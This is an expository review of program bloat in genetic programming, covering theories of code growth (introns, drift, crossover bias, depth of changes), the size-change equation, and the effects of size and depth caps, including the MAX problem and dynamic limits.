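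The strength of this reply depends on whether unoptimised code can protect anything. Silva and Costa doubt that it can, and point out that the experiments supporting protection in trees had considered only inviable code. Their doubt is reasonable for small programs, like P + (x − x) in the first section, but less reasonable for very large ones. In Langdon's multiplexer trees, much of the code that protected the core was unoptimised and lay beneath subtrees with constant values.

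The narrow version of the protection theory, in which inviable code causes bloat by protecting programs from damage, seems to be wrong for trees. A broader version, in which selection favours programs whose children are rarely damaged, could still be right. Removal bias could also still explain bloat if it depends on the size of the removed branch and not on whether the code is inviable.

Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, goes further and argues that his evidence directly contradicts intron theories of tree-based GP. His alternative theory still shares part of the protection argument, that changes far from the root are less likely to hurt a child's chances of survival. The theories differ mainly on whether introns have any special role in this.

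### Introns in linear programs

Luke's experiment used trees, but most of the protection theory came from work on linear GP, where idle code works differently. If one instruction stores x + y in a register and a later one overwrites that value with 2 before anything reads it, the first instruction is inviable. A system can find such instructions from the program's structure alone and skip them when it measures fitness.

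Introns in a linear program can sit between any two active instructions, and crossover can remove a few of them without changing the instructions that follow. In a tree, introns have to sit beneath a function that ignores them, and replacing a node also replaces everything below it.

In *On Linear Genetic Programming*, Brameier (2004) studied where these introns come from. When he used only mutations that change individual instructions, almost all the introns appeared and spread through neutral changes. He also found that programs may not grow at all if the system rejects every neutral change and keeps each step as small as possible.

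A system that rejects neutral changes will reject the addition of a single idle instruction, because it doesn't change what the program does. But if one step can add several instructions, an idle one can arrive together with a useful one, and the child may be fitter than its parent. The system then accepts both, which is hitchhiking on a small scale. A large step can also cut off several active instructions and turn them into introns. Brameier therefore limited how many active instructions could gain or lose their effect in one step.

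Part of this result follows almost by definition, since a rule against neutral changes is largely a rule against adding introns one at a time. It still casts doubt on the usual explanation that introns spread because they protect programs from damage. Brameier and Banzhaf had already argued in *Neutral Variations Cause Bloat in Linear GP* (2003) that neutral crossover, rather than destructive crossover, is the main cause of growth in linear programs. In their account, introns accumulate mainly because neutral changes keep adding them, and damage to programs without introns matters less.

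Crossover greatly increased program size in Brameier's experiments, while mutation had little effect on it, even when he set no explicit limit on step size. The mutations that gave the best solutions changed one instruction at a time, acted only on active code, and kept growth to a minimum without a length penalty.

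## Explanations based on selection and the distribution of program sizes

Some theories of bloat give introns no special role, so Luke's marking experiment isn't evidence against them. They are based on the number of possible programs of each length, the depth of a change in a program's tree, or how crossover spreads program sizes through a population. In each theory, programs grow only because selection acts on these differences.

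### More long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, argued that growth is inherent in any search with a fixed scoring rule and variable-length programs. Once improvements become rare, most surviving programs are only as fit as earlier ones. There are far more long programs than short ones at any given fitness, so a search that moves at random among equally fit programs tends to move to longer ones.

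With the four functions and six inputs of Langdon's multiplexer runs, there are about 93 times as many programs with 103 nodes as with 101. The proportion of programs with each behaviour levels off above a certain length, a premise also used in the argument for quadratic growth. Langdon has proved this for linear programs and supported it with experiments for trees. If 101 nodes is long enough for this to apply, there are also about 93 times as many perfect programs with 103 nodes as with 101. A perfect program picked at random from the two groups would then have 103 nodes about 99% of the time.

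This theory explains bloat as drift, since longer programs gain nothing from their length. Many of them are a shorter program with idle code attached, and that code doesn't have to protect anything. The argument assumes that the search is not biased toward any length when it tries new programs. Subtree crossover doesn't meet this assumption because it conserves average program size, so growth under it has to come from the selection of parents.

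### The size-change equation

In 1970 George Price, who worked on biological evolution, published a theorem about how selection changes the average of any measurable trait. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, applied it to evolutionary algorithms, with fitness as the trait. If the trait is program size, and crossover makes all the children, the theorem gives:

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

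The covariance is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter and negative when smaller ones do. Fitness here means the expected number of times a program becomes a parent. The score itself can go into the equation if the system picks parents in proportion to their scores, but not if it uses tournaments, where only the order of the scores matters.

Let s be a program's size and w the expected number of times it becomes a parent. If we count a parent once each time the system picks it, the parents' mean size is mean(w·s)/mean(w). The covariance of s and w is mean(w·s) − mean(w)·mean(s), so the parents' mean size exceeds the population's by Cov(s, w)/mean(w). Crossover conserves average size, so the children have the same expected mean size as the parents.

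Suppose the four programs from the first section compete in tournaments of two, where the system may draw the same program twice. From best to worst, the programs win 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 of the tournaments, and their sizes are 5, 5, 3 and 5 nodes. The parents' expected mean size is therefore 4.625 nodes, compared with a population mean of 4.5. The expected increase of 0.125 nodes occurs entirely because the one small program has a below-average score.

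The equation describes how average program size changes, but it doesn't explain why larger programs should have more children. Each theory of bloat gives a different reason. Under the protection theory, for example, damaged children tend to be small and lose their tournaments. The equation needs an extra term if variation itself changes the average size, as mutation does when it inserts more code than it removes.

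### Runs with and without selection

If parents are chosen without regard to fitness, every program has the same expected number of children. The covariance between size and number of children is then zero, so size should have no tendency to rise or fall. Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection on the Santa Fe ant problem and concluded that selection caused the growth. They later got the same result with mutation instead of crossover.

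Mean program size changes even without selection, because some programs happen to have more children than expected. When Langdon switched selection off for many generations on the multiplexer, the mean size wandered up and down. This wandering eventually ends when every program is a single leaf, because crossover can then only swap one leaf for another and the programs can never grow again. Langdon compares this to a gambler with limited money who keeps playing a fair game, eventually loses everything and can't make another bet.

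To separate the possible causes of growth, Langdon (1998) also tested three searches without a population on the Santa Fe trail, alongside one with a population. A hill climber keeps one program and changes it, normally accepting the new version if it is at least as good. A strict hill climber accepts only improvements. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program, but less often as the run goes on. Langdon used two kinds of subtree mutation in these searches. One had no bias towards any length, so it tended to produce longer programs because there are more of them. The other was length-neutral.

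Programs bloated with the unbiased mutation. With the length-neutral mutation, they didn't bloat under simulated annealing or either kind of hill climbing, but they still bloated in a population. Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes: unbiased changes tend to produce bigger trees, and longer programs have an advantage in a population because they usually reproduce more accurately. The counting argument therefore explains only some of the growth.

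### The depth of a change

Luke proposed a reason other than introns why longer programs would reproduce more accurately. In a larger tree, a random change from crossover or mutation usually falls farther from the root, where it is less likely to hurt the child's chances of survival.

The size of this advantage depends on how quickly changes fade. Suppose the trees are full, all their functions take two arguments, and each function between a change and the root has a 10% chance of absorbing the change.

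| Nodes in the tree | Average depth of a random node | Average size of the subtree below it, including the node | Chance that a change reaches the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 79% |
| 63 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 66% |
| 255 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 54% |

In this example, 46% of the 255-node tree's children behave the same as their parent, compared with 21% of the 15-node tree's children. The larger tree has this advantage even though a change to any of its nodes could affect the output at the root.

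Depth also affects how much code a child loses. If crossover replaces one of the two main branches of the 63-node tree with a five-node subtree, the tree loses 31 nodes and the child has 37. If the same subtree replaces a leaf instead, the child has 67 nodes and is more likely to survive. Luke found that the depth of the change correlated strongly with the average size of the parents and the size of the removed subtree, which together help determine the child's size.

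Langdon's Fibonacci experiment, two decades later, supports the idea that deep changes do less harm. But its trees had evolved for 1,000 generations, and most were deep enough for the effect of a change to disappear. Bloat usually starts much earlier, when trees are only a few levels deep and the advantage of depth is probably smaller.

### Crossover bias

Crossover keeps the average size the same but changes individual sizes a great deal. Suppose two full trees of 15 nodes exchange subtrees, with every node equally likely to be the crossover point. Each child has a 38% chance of having 15 nodes again, a 3.6% chance of having 29, and a 3.6% chance of being a single leaf, which happens when a leaf from one parent replaces the whole of the other.

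Repeated crossovers spread the sizes much further. A program can't have fewer than one node but can grow to any size, so the average can stay at 15 only if many small programs balance a few large ones. *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and Dignum, 2006) proposes a formula for the sizes that crossover eventually produces without selection.

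Poli and colleagues reasoned that after enough crossovers, every node has reached its position through some exchange, so the different parts of a tree are no longer related to each other. The tree then resembles a family in which each member independently has a fixed number of children, a, with probability p, and otherwise has none. This is a branching process, and the distribution of its family sizes is known. Earlier researchers had studied the case a = 1, where every program is a simple chain, and found that the frequency of each length under crossover is proportional to its frequency in a branching process multiplied by the length. Poli and colleagues assumed that the same correction applies to trees.

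If every function takes a arguments, the share of programs with n functions is then:

Pr(n) = (1 − ap) · C(an + 1, n) · (1 − p)^((a−1)n+1) · pⁿ

Here C(an + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from an + 1. Statisticians call this a Lagrange distribution of the second kind. The value of p comes from the fact that crossover doesn't change the mean size, μ. For binary trees, a is 2, a program with n functions has 2n + 1 nodes, and the condition on the mean gives:

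p = (2μ + 1 − √(4μ + 5)) / (4(μ + 1))

If all the trees start with 15 nodes, p = (31 − √65)/64, or about 0.358. A single leaf has no functions, so its share is Pr(0) = (1 − 2p)(1 − p), which is about 18%.

| Nodes | Share of programs | Share with this size or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30.7% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 40.3% |
| 7 | 7.7% | 48.0% |
| 9 | 6.4% | 54.4% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 68.4% |
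| 31 | 1.5% | 86.9% |

Every program started with 15 nodes, but about 40% of the programs have five or fewer and about 5% have more than 49.

On most problems these tiny programs are useless, so selection rejects them and picks larger parents. If it rejected every program with five nodes or fewer and ignored size among the others, the parents would average 23 nodes instead of 15. Crossover would then spread sizes around the new average and make more small programs for selection to reject. The crossover bias theory attributes bloat to this cycle. Real populations should grow more slowly than this, because sizes take several generations to spread out and selection is rarely so strict.

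The pressure also weakens as programs grow, because tiny programs become less common. According to the formula, single leaves make up 18% of the population when the mean program size is 15 nodes, 4.6% when it is 150 and 1.3% when it is 1,500.

### Testing the formula

Poli and colleagues could prove that crossover leads to this distribution only when all programs are chains, so they ran populations of 100,000 programs for 500 generations without selection, using functions with one to five arguments. The program sizes matched the formula closely. They also calculated numerically how one generation of crossover would change the distribution given by the formula. In the example they report, the share of programs at each size changed by less than 0.05% of its value, as expected if the distribution is stable.

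In *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, Dignum and Poli (2008) made twenty runs with binary trees that started at 15 nodes, again with 100,000 programs and 500 generations. The final average size was 14.49 nodes, and the distribution of sizes closely matched the predicted one. They then extended the formula to programs that mix functions with different numbers of arguments. This version is approximate, but it was accurate for all but the very shortest programs.

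These runs chose crossover points uniformly. Many GP systems follow Koza's rule of favouring functions, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

Selection also changes the distribution. In one of Langdon's long multiplexer runs, the average tree had about 82,500 nodes at generation 2,500. The formula predicted the most common sizes and both extremes reasonably well, but some groups of trees were more similar in size than crossover alone should produce. Langdon found such groups in every generation from 35 to 2,500, which suggests that even very weak selection keeps affecting tree sizes.

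### Penalising repeated programs

Few different short programs exist, so a population full of short programs contains many repeats. Poli and colleagues calculated how often crossover recreates a given program when the average size is 27.3 nodes. With two functions and two terminals, it recreates a given one-node program once every 16 crossovers on average, a given three-node program once every 89, and a given 21-node program less than once every 77 million.

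Dignum and Poli used repeated programs to test the crossover bias theory. Their system counted how often it had made each program and penalised the program once the count passed a limit. The penalty did not depend on size, but because most repeats are short, it mainly stopped short programs from becoming parents, though crossover could still make them.

In the first test, on the 4-bit parity problem, all programs had the same fitness apart from the penalty. Average program size rose, more so when the limit was tighter. Even a limit of 200 repeats led to much larger programs. So programs can grow without any task to solve, as long as something keeps short programs from becoming parents.

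Adding the penalty to normal selection made programs grow faster, but only when the limit was below about 15 repeats on the ant problem and about five on parity. Perhaps normal selection was already rejecting most of the short programs that a looser limit would have penalized.

Dignum and Poli also reversed the rule and penalised programs until the system had made them a certain number of times. This favoured short programs, and growth on the ant problem fell sharply even when a program needed only one repeat to escape the penalty. They left open whether the method helps to find better solutions. It could easily make them harder to find, since it penalises every new program, including any that improves on its parents.

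The experiment shows that rejecting short programs is enough to cause growth. It's weaker evidence that this is why ordinary populations grow, because the penalty itself put short programs at a disadvantage. The size-change equation implies growth in that case whichever theory is right. To settle the matter, one would need to know how much of the growth in a normal run comes from the rejection of tiny programs. (The theory also had a practical result, a method called operator equalisation that controls the distribution of sizes directly.)

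### Population size

*The impact of population size on code growth in GP* (Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi, 2008) pointed out two weaknesses in the crossover bias theory. The theory assumed that a population was large enough to contain programs of every relevant size, and it didn't explain what it meant for short programs to be unfit.

Population size matters because the shortest programs become rare as average program size rises. When the mean is 1,500 nodes, the formula gives about 67 single leaves in a population of 5,000 but fewer than one in a population of 50. A small population may go several generations without any, so selection has fewer short programs to reject. Poli and colleagues predicted that smaller populations would bloat more slowly, and found this in experiments on two standard problems.

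A small population still isn't a cure, as the huge trees in Langdon's multiplexer runs with only 50 programs show.

To address the other weakness, they proposed that bloat should occur only where short programs are less fit than long ones in a sample that favours fitter programs. An ordinary random sample is less useful because it consists mostly of poor programs that a real search would soon discard. One suitable method is Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which moves through the possible programs at random but spends more time on the fitter ones. In principle, a researcher could use such a sample to predict whether a problem will cause bloat before running GP on it. The experiments supported this part of the theory too.

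### Elitism

Many systems use elitism, which means copying the best programs unchanged into the next generation. *Elitism reduces bloat in genetic programming* (2008) reports that elitism slowed the growth of mean program size in tests with two GP systems and four problems. This makes sense if programs grow because larger ones have fewer damaged children. An elite program survives even if all its children are worse, so a short one doesn't depend on accurate reproduction.

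In *Elitism, Fitness, and Growth*, Gonzalez and Hougen (2009) found that the effect depends on what happens when fitness stops improving. Instead of programs, they used arrays of the numbers 0, 1 and 4, and the sum of an array determined its fitness. The population had 500 arrays, each starting with 10 to 15 numbers. Crossover exchanged short segments that could differ in length, so arrays could grow. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

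| Fitness as the sum rises | Without elitism | With elitism |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs to 100 and stays there | Arrays keep growing | Arrays keep growing (100 elites) |
| Climbs to 100, then drops to 99 and stays there | Growth stops | Growth stops at a smaller size (100 elites) |
| As above, but with another climb much later | Arrays grow until they reach the second climb | The population doesn't reach the second climb (15 elites) |

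In the first case, a larger sum did not increase an array's fitness, but it made the array's children less likely to fall below the maximum. Long arrays therefore kept spreading, much as large programs do under the protection theory. In the second case, an array that grew too far lost one point of fitness, which was enough to stop growth even without elites.

The last row shows that growth is not always waste. Without elitism, the arrays grew for a while with no benefit and then reached sums that gave much higher fitness. Keeping fifteen elites, 3% of the population, was enough to prevent this. These artificial arrays differ greatly from real programs, so the experiment is better evidence that elitism can stall a search than that it often does. Gonzalez and Hougen also found that elitism had little effect on average fitness in the second case, so a user would get smaller arrays but not noticeably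 fitter ones.

### Where the theories conflict

The counting argument and crossover bias imply different program sizes when variation acts without selection. A search that sampled all programs evenly would nearly always find long ones, because far more of them exist. Crossover without selection instead fills the population with short programs. The counting argument in its simple form therefore can't describe growth under crossover, even if long programs are more numerous at every level of fitness.

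Soule and Heckendorn thought their 2002 results also seemed to refute drift. They found that the harm from crossover depended on the size of the removed branch but hardly on that of the inserted one. Both branches affect the child's length equally, so both should matter if the number of programs at each length is the whole explanation. Drift also doesn't explain why their single-node mutations, which leave length unchanged, increased growth. These results are good evidence that drift isn't the only cause, but they don't rule it out as one cause. In Langdon's tests with simulated annealing and hill climbing, whether programs grew depended on the choice of mutation, even though there was no population in which long programs could out-reproduce short ones.

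Crossover bias does not explain why programs also bloat when mutation makes all the children. Luke's theory covers both mutation and crossover. The two theories also differ on which children selection rejects. Under crossover bias, selection mainly rejects tiny programs, which even a large parent can produce if crossover replaces most of its tree. Under Luke's theory, selection mainly rejects children that crossover changed near the root, which small parents produce more often.

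Langdon's long multiplexer runs give some evidence on this point. In a typical run, he examined 6,695 unfit children whose parents both had perfect scores. Compared with the parent that supplied the root, 51% of the children were smaller, 30% were larger and 19% were the same size. Damaging crossovers therefore tended to remove more code than they added, but this mattered much less than the small size of most of the parents. Growth at this late stage thus came mainly from the vulnerability of small trees. Crossover bias could matter more in the early generations, when tiny programs are common.

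Several of these causes can act at once, since each can add to the covariance between size and fitness. They all depend on selection, and growth stops when the system chooses parents at random. Even with selection, Langdon saw average size fall over many generations in some runs, too consistently to be chance. He suspected that smaller trees with unusually robust code had taken over for a time, but found no hard evidence of this.

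## Size and depth caps and how populations respond

Most GP systems cap program growth by rejecting every child above a fixed size or depth. This stops bloat at the cap whatever its causes, but it leaves those causes in place, so selection keeps favouring larger programs and crossover keeps producing children that are too big. Programs grow until they approach the cap and then stay near it. How this affects the search depends on what the system does with oversized children and on whether the cap limits node count or tree depth.

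### What replaces an oversized child

The system measures each child before running it, so rejecting one takes very little computation. Koza's rule is to replace a rejected child with a copy of a parent in the next generation. Gathercole (1998), in *An Investigation of Supervised Learning in Genetic Programming*, describes two alternatives: repeating the crossover until it gives a legal child, and pruning the child until it fits. In his own experiments, he took both children of each crossover and kept one that was legal.

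When crossover swaps subtrees between two parents that are within a size cap, at least one of the two children is also within it, because the children have as many nodes in total as their parents. The same is true of a depth cap, because the longest paths through the two crossover points have the same total length before and after the swap. Another way to enforce a cap is to let the oversized child into the population with a fitness so low that it never becomes a parent.

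The choice matters because large parents produce most of the oversized children. Suppose the cap is 63 nodes, and half of the population are full trees with 15 nodes and half are full trees with 63. Crossover chooses its points uniformly, and the donor is equally likely to be either size. A 15-node parent then produces an oversized child 0.7% of the time, when it receives a whole 63-node tree, while a 63-node parent produces one 31% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of legal children are as fit as their parent, whatever the parent's size. The table gives the share of each parent's children that are as fit as the parent, counting any replacement as a child.

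| What replaces an oversized child | 15-node parents | 63-node parents |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the parent | 31% | 52% |
| Another attempt at crossover | 30% | 30% |
| Nothing: the child stays, with the worst fitness | 30% | 21% |

Copying the parent gives the larger trees a 1.7-fold advantage, even though crossover is equally harmful to both sizes. This is the same effect that the protection theory describes, but the cap provides the protection instead of introns. Giving oversized children the worst fitness favours the smaller trees instead. The advantage from copying shrinks as crossover becomes less harmful, and would be about 3% if 90% of legal children were as fit as their parent.

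Silva and Costa make the same argument in general terms. They write that large parents get copied more often than small ones, so the largest programs fill the population and program sizes quickly reach the limit. They are also wary of repeating crossover, which gives it more chances to make tiny, useless programs. They think accepting oversized children and assigning them very bad fitness looks better in theory, but they leave a comparison of the rules to future work. The case against copying parents is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on experiment.

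### How soon a cap takes effect

Koza did not regard his depth cap of 17 as a significant constraint, but bloating populations reach it early. Langdon estimated that this takes about twelve generations, based on earlier regression runs in which the initial random trees had an average depth of 3.64 and depth rose by 1.2 levels per generation. Those figures give (17 − 3.64)/1.2 = 11.1, though he reports 12.

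Langdon then compared one run without a cap, one with a depth cap of 17 and one with a size cap of 200 nodes, all on a regression problem with a polynomial of degree five. Average size and depth were almost identical in all three until generation 12, when the capped populations began to diverge from the uncapped one. Both caps took effect in the same generation by coincidence. Langdon found the match with his estimate surprisingly good given how much runs vary, but one run of each kind provides only a rough confirmation.

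The same calculation applies to the growth rates in his longer runs. If trees start at a similar depth, a population that gains 2.4 levels per generation, as on the quartic problem, reaches the cap in about six generations. At the multiplexer's 0.6 levels per generation, it takes about 22. A typical 50-generation run would therefore spend more than half its time at the cap on any of these problems. Rejections start earlier, since the deepest trees reach the cap before the average tree does.

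### Depth caps and the shape of trees

With functions of two arguments, a depth cap of 17 allows trees of up to 262,143 nodes, but the programs in real populations are far smaller. Crane and McPhee (2006), in *The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming*, generated nearly 100 million programs under this cap, and the largest had 341 nodes. Once a population had reached the cap, its programs averaged about 42 nodes.

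The experiments used an artificial problem that causes bloat but hardly favours any particular size or shape. Every function in a tree is labelled 0 or 1, and every leaf is labelled 0. A tree has a fitness of 1 if its root is labelled 1 and everything else is labelled 0, and 0 otherwise. A single leaf is the only shape that always fails. The runs started from full trees of depth 2, lasted 3,000 generations and used only crossover to create children. Programs above the cap got a fitness of 0.

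The average is so low because evolved trees resemble random trees much more than full ones. Langdon's formula for typical trees gives about 46 nodes at depth 17, although it's only approximate for trees this small. A tree would have to be almost full to approach 262,143 nodes, and crossover produces such trees extremely rarely. In practice, a depth cap of 17 is therefore a fairly tight limit on size as well.

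A depth cap also makes trees bushier than a size cap does. A binary tree with 31 nodes can have any depth from 4, if it's full, to 15, if it's a chain with a leaf at every step. A depth cap of 8 rules out the long, thin versions, while a size cap of 31 nodes allows them all. Once a tree reaches the depth cap, it can gain nodes only by filling gaps in the levels it already has.

In Crane and McPhee's runs, the caps had a small effect on tree shape. As trees grew, their average size and depth rose together along roughly the same curve. Populations with a size cap stayed on this curve, while those with a depth cap settled slightly below it, so their trees were a little shallower and bushier for a given size.

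The bushier trees expected under a depth cap could help or hurt, depending on the problem. Langdon pointed out that bushy trees are more likely than random ones to solve parity problems, so a depth cap may have an unintended benefit. Silva and Costa later measured how full the trees were under both kinds of limit. Depth limits gave fuller trees, as expected, but fullness did not seem to affect search performance.

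A depth cap also gives a much weaker guarantee about tree size than a size cap does. Under a depth cap of 23, Crane and McPhee usually saw average tree size settle at about 70 nodes. In one run it settled at about 50,000, with individual trees above 3.7 million nodes, and the run took eight hours instead of five minutes. They first suspected a software error but concluded that the run was valid. By chance, its early population had come to consist of large, bushy trees, which probably produced more trees like themselves. This happened only once in hundreds of runs, but a size cap would have prevented it. Partly for this reason, Crane and McPhee tentatively recommend size caps.

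### Strong and weak caps

The average size of programs in a population can keep changing after it reaches the cap. McPhee, Jarvis and Crane (2004), in *On the Strength of Size Limits in Linear Genetic Programming*, studied this in linear structures, where size and depth are the same, and distinguished between strong and weak limits. Under a strong limit, average size settles at a fairly stable value. Under a weak one, it seems to wander at random within a bounded region. Their theoretical analysis suggests that the wandering results from uneven sampling of the possible programs.

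For trees, Crane and McPhee measured a cap's strength by the standard deviation of the population's average size after it had settled, with a smaller deviation meaning a stronger cap. They tested ten depth caps from 5 to 50 and thirteen size caps from 50 to 15,000 nodes, with about 30 runs for each. The average varied by no more than about three nodes with a depth cap of 8, but by as much as 200 with a depth cap of 50. With suitable values, both kinds of cap had nearly the same effect on average size.

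These results help with planning because a strong cap makes it easier to predict how much computation a run will need. They can't show whether a strong cap harms the search, since every program in these runs was either perfect or worthless and the starting population was already perfect. The averages may also depend on how the system enforced the cap. Giving oversized programs a fitness of 0 puts large parents at a disadvantage, as in the earlier example, so the averages might settle closer to the cap in a system that replaces oversized offspring with copies of their parents.

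### Faster growth before the cap

A cap may even speed up growth at the start of a run. In *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, Dignum and Poli first removed selection by giving every program on the ant problem the same fitness, and imposed caps of 25, 50 and 100 nodes. Very short programs, which crossover already makes in large numbers, became more common under the caps.

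Dignum and Poli had no formula for the distribution of program sizes under a cap. A likely reason the cap changes this distribution is that it removes large children but keeps the small ones from the same crossovers. This lowers the average size, and crossover makes more tiny programs when the average is lower.

The crossover bias theory predicts that, under selection, a cap that leads to more tiny programs should make the average program size rise towards the cap faster than it would without one, because selection has more tiny programs to reject.

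Dignum and Poli tested size caps of 75, 100, 125 and 150 nodes on 4-bit parity. They recorded the most common program length in each generation and averaged it over 100 runs. The most common length was greater with smaller caps for the first 10 or 15 generations, until the populations reached their caps.

Dignum and Poli suggest that earlier researchers missed the effect because they almost never reported the most common program length. This length can rise even when the average falls. For example, five programs with 20, 20, 40, 80 and 140 nodes have an average of 60 nodes and a most common length of 20. If a cap of 75 turned them into programs with 20, 40, 70, 70 and 70 nodes, the average would fall to 54, but the most common length would rise to 70. The experiment therefore shows that typical programs moved towards the cap sooner, but not that the capped runs used more memory or time than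 the uncapped ones.

It also doesn't fully isolate the cause. An increase in the number of tiny programs would explain the result, but replacing oversized children with copies of their parents would push programs in the same direction.

Dignum and Poli suggest imposing a cap only when it's needed, for example once average size passes a set threshold, rather than from the first generation. A cap far above the early program sizes has a similar effect, because it rejects few children at first. They also expect other methods of controlling bloat to speed up early growth, though perhaps less, if those methods produce more short programs.

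### Crowding and the MAX problem

Faster growth in the first 15 generations is a temporary problem, but crowding at the cap, when most of a population has gathered just under the limit, lasts longer. *An Adverse Interaction between Crossover and Restricted Tree Depth in Genetic Programming* (Gathercole and Ross, 1996) introduced the MAX problem, which shows how crowding can trap a search. The task is to build a program that returns the largest possible number from a few functions and constants without exceeding the cap. One can work out the best program by hand, so it's clear what a failed run is missing.

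Suppose the functions are addition and multiplication, the only leaf is the constant 0.5, and the cap allows four levels of functions above the leaves. The best programs are then full trees.

| Level | Best function | Value at each node |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the leaves | + | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Next level up | + | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Just below the root | + or × | 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Root | × | 4 × 4 = 16 |

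The same tree returns 4 + 4 = 8 if its root is + instead of ×. Near the leaves, multiplication lowers the result, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Selection therefore tends to remove multiplication while trees are small, although they will need it at the root once they are tall.

Suppose that every program in the population is a full tree that returns 8 and has + at the root, and that some of them have a × just below it. To change the function at the root, crossover has to replace the entire tree with a subtree from another program. A subtree that starts with the × has only three levels of functions and returns 2 × 2 = 4. The child therefore has the right root but returns half as much as its parents, so it will probably lose its first tournament. If it survived, two more crossovers could replace its branches with taller ones, raising its value from 4 to 8 and then to 16.

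Without the cap, crossover could improve the population in one step by replacing one branch below a × with a whole tree that returns 8. That side of the program would then return 2 × 8 = 16, and the whole program would return 16 + 4 = 20. But the new program would be six levels deep, and the cap allows only four.

The same thing happened in real runs with a depth cap of 5. The best possible value under that cap is 256, but Gathercole shows a typical failure that returns only 64, a tree with × at the root and + everywhere else. All the fit trees in the population had the same full shape, and none had a × on the level below the root. Crossover could put one there only by moving a tree with × at its root down a level, which would make the child too deep.

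This follows from how crossover works between full trees at the depth cap. Both children are legal only if the two crossover points are on the same level. For large trees, the chance of this is about one in three. (Gathercole gives one in four, because he keeps only the largest term of a sum.) Otherwise, the system keeps the child that received a subtree from lower down. Code can therefore move sideways or towards the root, but never away from it. Crossover also seldom changes the top of a large tree. In a full tree of depth 8, the root and the two nodes below it are only 3 of the 511 nodes.

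Gathercole ran each version of the problem 50 times, with a population of 200 programs, tournaments of six and at most 500 generations. The failure rate rose rapidly as the cap increased when the leaves were 0.5, but not when they were 1, which makes multiplication useful one level sooner.

With mutation, every run solved the version of the problem with leaves of 0.5, at every depth Gathercole tested. He mutated 40% of the children, changing a single node in half of them and giving the other half a new random subtree. The success makes sense, because changing one + to × just below the root of the stuck tree doubles its value from 64 to 128. But mutation was not enough on a version with multiplication, division and leaves of 0.9, where a better tree often needs a large new branch.

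Size caps can trap a search in another way. With leaves of 0.25 and a cap of 81 nodes, the best programs multiply four sums: 2.75 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 43. A typical failed run ended with three larger sums: 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.25, or about 39.8. Turning the second program into the first requires shortening all three sums and adding a fourth in the same step. Shortening just one sum lowers the value, so selection removes the result. Neither crossover between such trees nor a change to a single node can produce a fitter program. The failed run's value is only about 7% below the best, and Gathercole partly attributes the failure to the problem itself, which rewards larger sums until they block further improvement.

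With size caps, mutation greatly increased the success rate with leaves of 0.25, but with leaves of 0.5 it seemed to make the search worse under the larger caps.

The MAX problem shows that a cap can trap a search, but not how often this happens in practice. Its best program fills the cap by design, while the solution to an ordinary problem may be much smaller. Gathercole says the problem doesn't represent all of GP. In 1997, Langdon and Poli also studied it, using deeper trees and different levels of selection pressure. They found that a population can get stuck even when its programs are still very varied, but that in many cases it can escape if it has enough time.

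### What a cap does well

The main advantage of a size cap is that it limits the amount of computation before a run starts. If programs are capped at 200 nodes, a population of 500 tested on 100 fitness cases for 50 generations executes at most 500 million nodes. A cap is also simple to add. It works with any problem and any selection method, and the user doesn't have to decide how much fitness to trade for a smaller program.

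A cap limits the total amount of code, but it doesn't make the programs under it any less wasteful. Silva and Costa measured inviable code in runs with several kinds of limit, and on the ant problem it rarely fell below 60% of the code and reached as much as 85%.

Some evidence suggests that an ordinary cap does little harm to fitness. In the same experiments, Koza's fixed depth cap of 17 had the highest success rate of seven methods on both regression and the multiplexer. But the other six also limited size or depth, mostly more tightly. The comparison shows that a loose cap can do as well as tighter ones, but it included no runs without a cap.

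### Limits that rise with the best program

A fixed cap is hard to choose because the user rarely knows how large the solution has to be. A cap that is too low excludes the solution, and one that is too high doesn't limit growth for much of the run. In 2003, Sara Silva and Jonas Almeida instead proposed a limit that starts low and rises only when a program that exceeds it is fitter than any found so far.

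The depth limit starts at the maximum depth of the initial random trees, usually 6. If a child is deeper than the limit, the system replaces it with a copy of a parent, unless the child is the best program found so far. In that case, the system accepts the child and raises the limit to the child's depth. Suppose the limit is 6 and the lowest error so far is 5. The system rejects a child of depth 8 if its error is 6, but accepts it if its error is 4, and from then on the limit is 8 for every program.

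In early tests on regression and 3-bit parity, a starting limit of 6 kept trees smaller than a starting limit of 9, with no loss in the ability to find good solutions. The method also produces a series of increasingly deep and accurate programs, so a user who needs to understand the result can choose an earlier, simpler one.

Silva later added two variants. In the "heavy" variant, the limit also falls when a new best program is shallower than the current limit, though never below where it started. In the "very heavy" variant, it can fall below its starting value too. When the limit falls, programs that are now too deep stay in the population, but their children can't be deeper than the deeper parent.

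Another version limits the number of nodes instead of the depth. At first it performed poorly on parity. Silva and Costa suspected that it was too strict, because near the limit almost any added node led to rejection. They therefore let two parents within the limit have a child of any size. If that child exceeded the limit, its descendants had to obey the stricter rule for oversized parents.

In their 2009 article reviewing bloat theories, Silva and Costa also compared these methods with the fixed depth cap of 17 on four problems. They ran each method 30 times per problem, with populations of 1,000 programs, 50 generations and tournaments of seven. The table compares the basic versions, in which the limit can only rise, with the fixed cap. "Same" means the difference was not statistically significant.

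| Problem | Best fitness, depth limit | Average tree size, depth limit | Best fitness, size limit | Average tree size, size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | Same | Smaller | Worse | Same |
| Artificial ant | Same | Smaller | Same | Same |
| 5-bit parity | Same | Smaller | Worse | Smaller |
| 11-bit multiplexer | Same | Smaller | Worse | Same |

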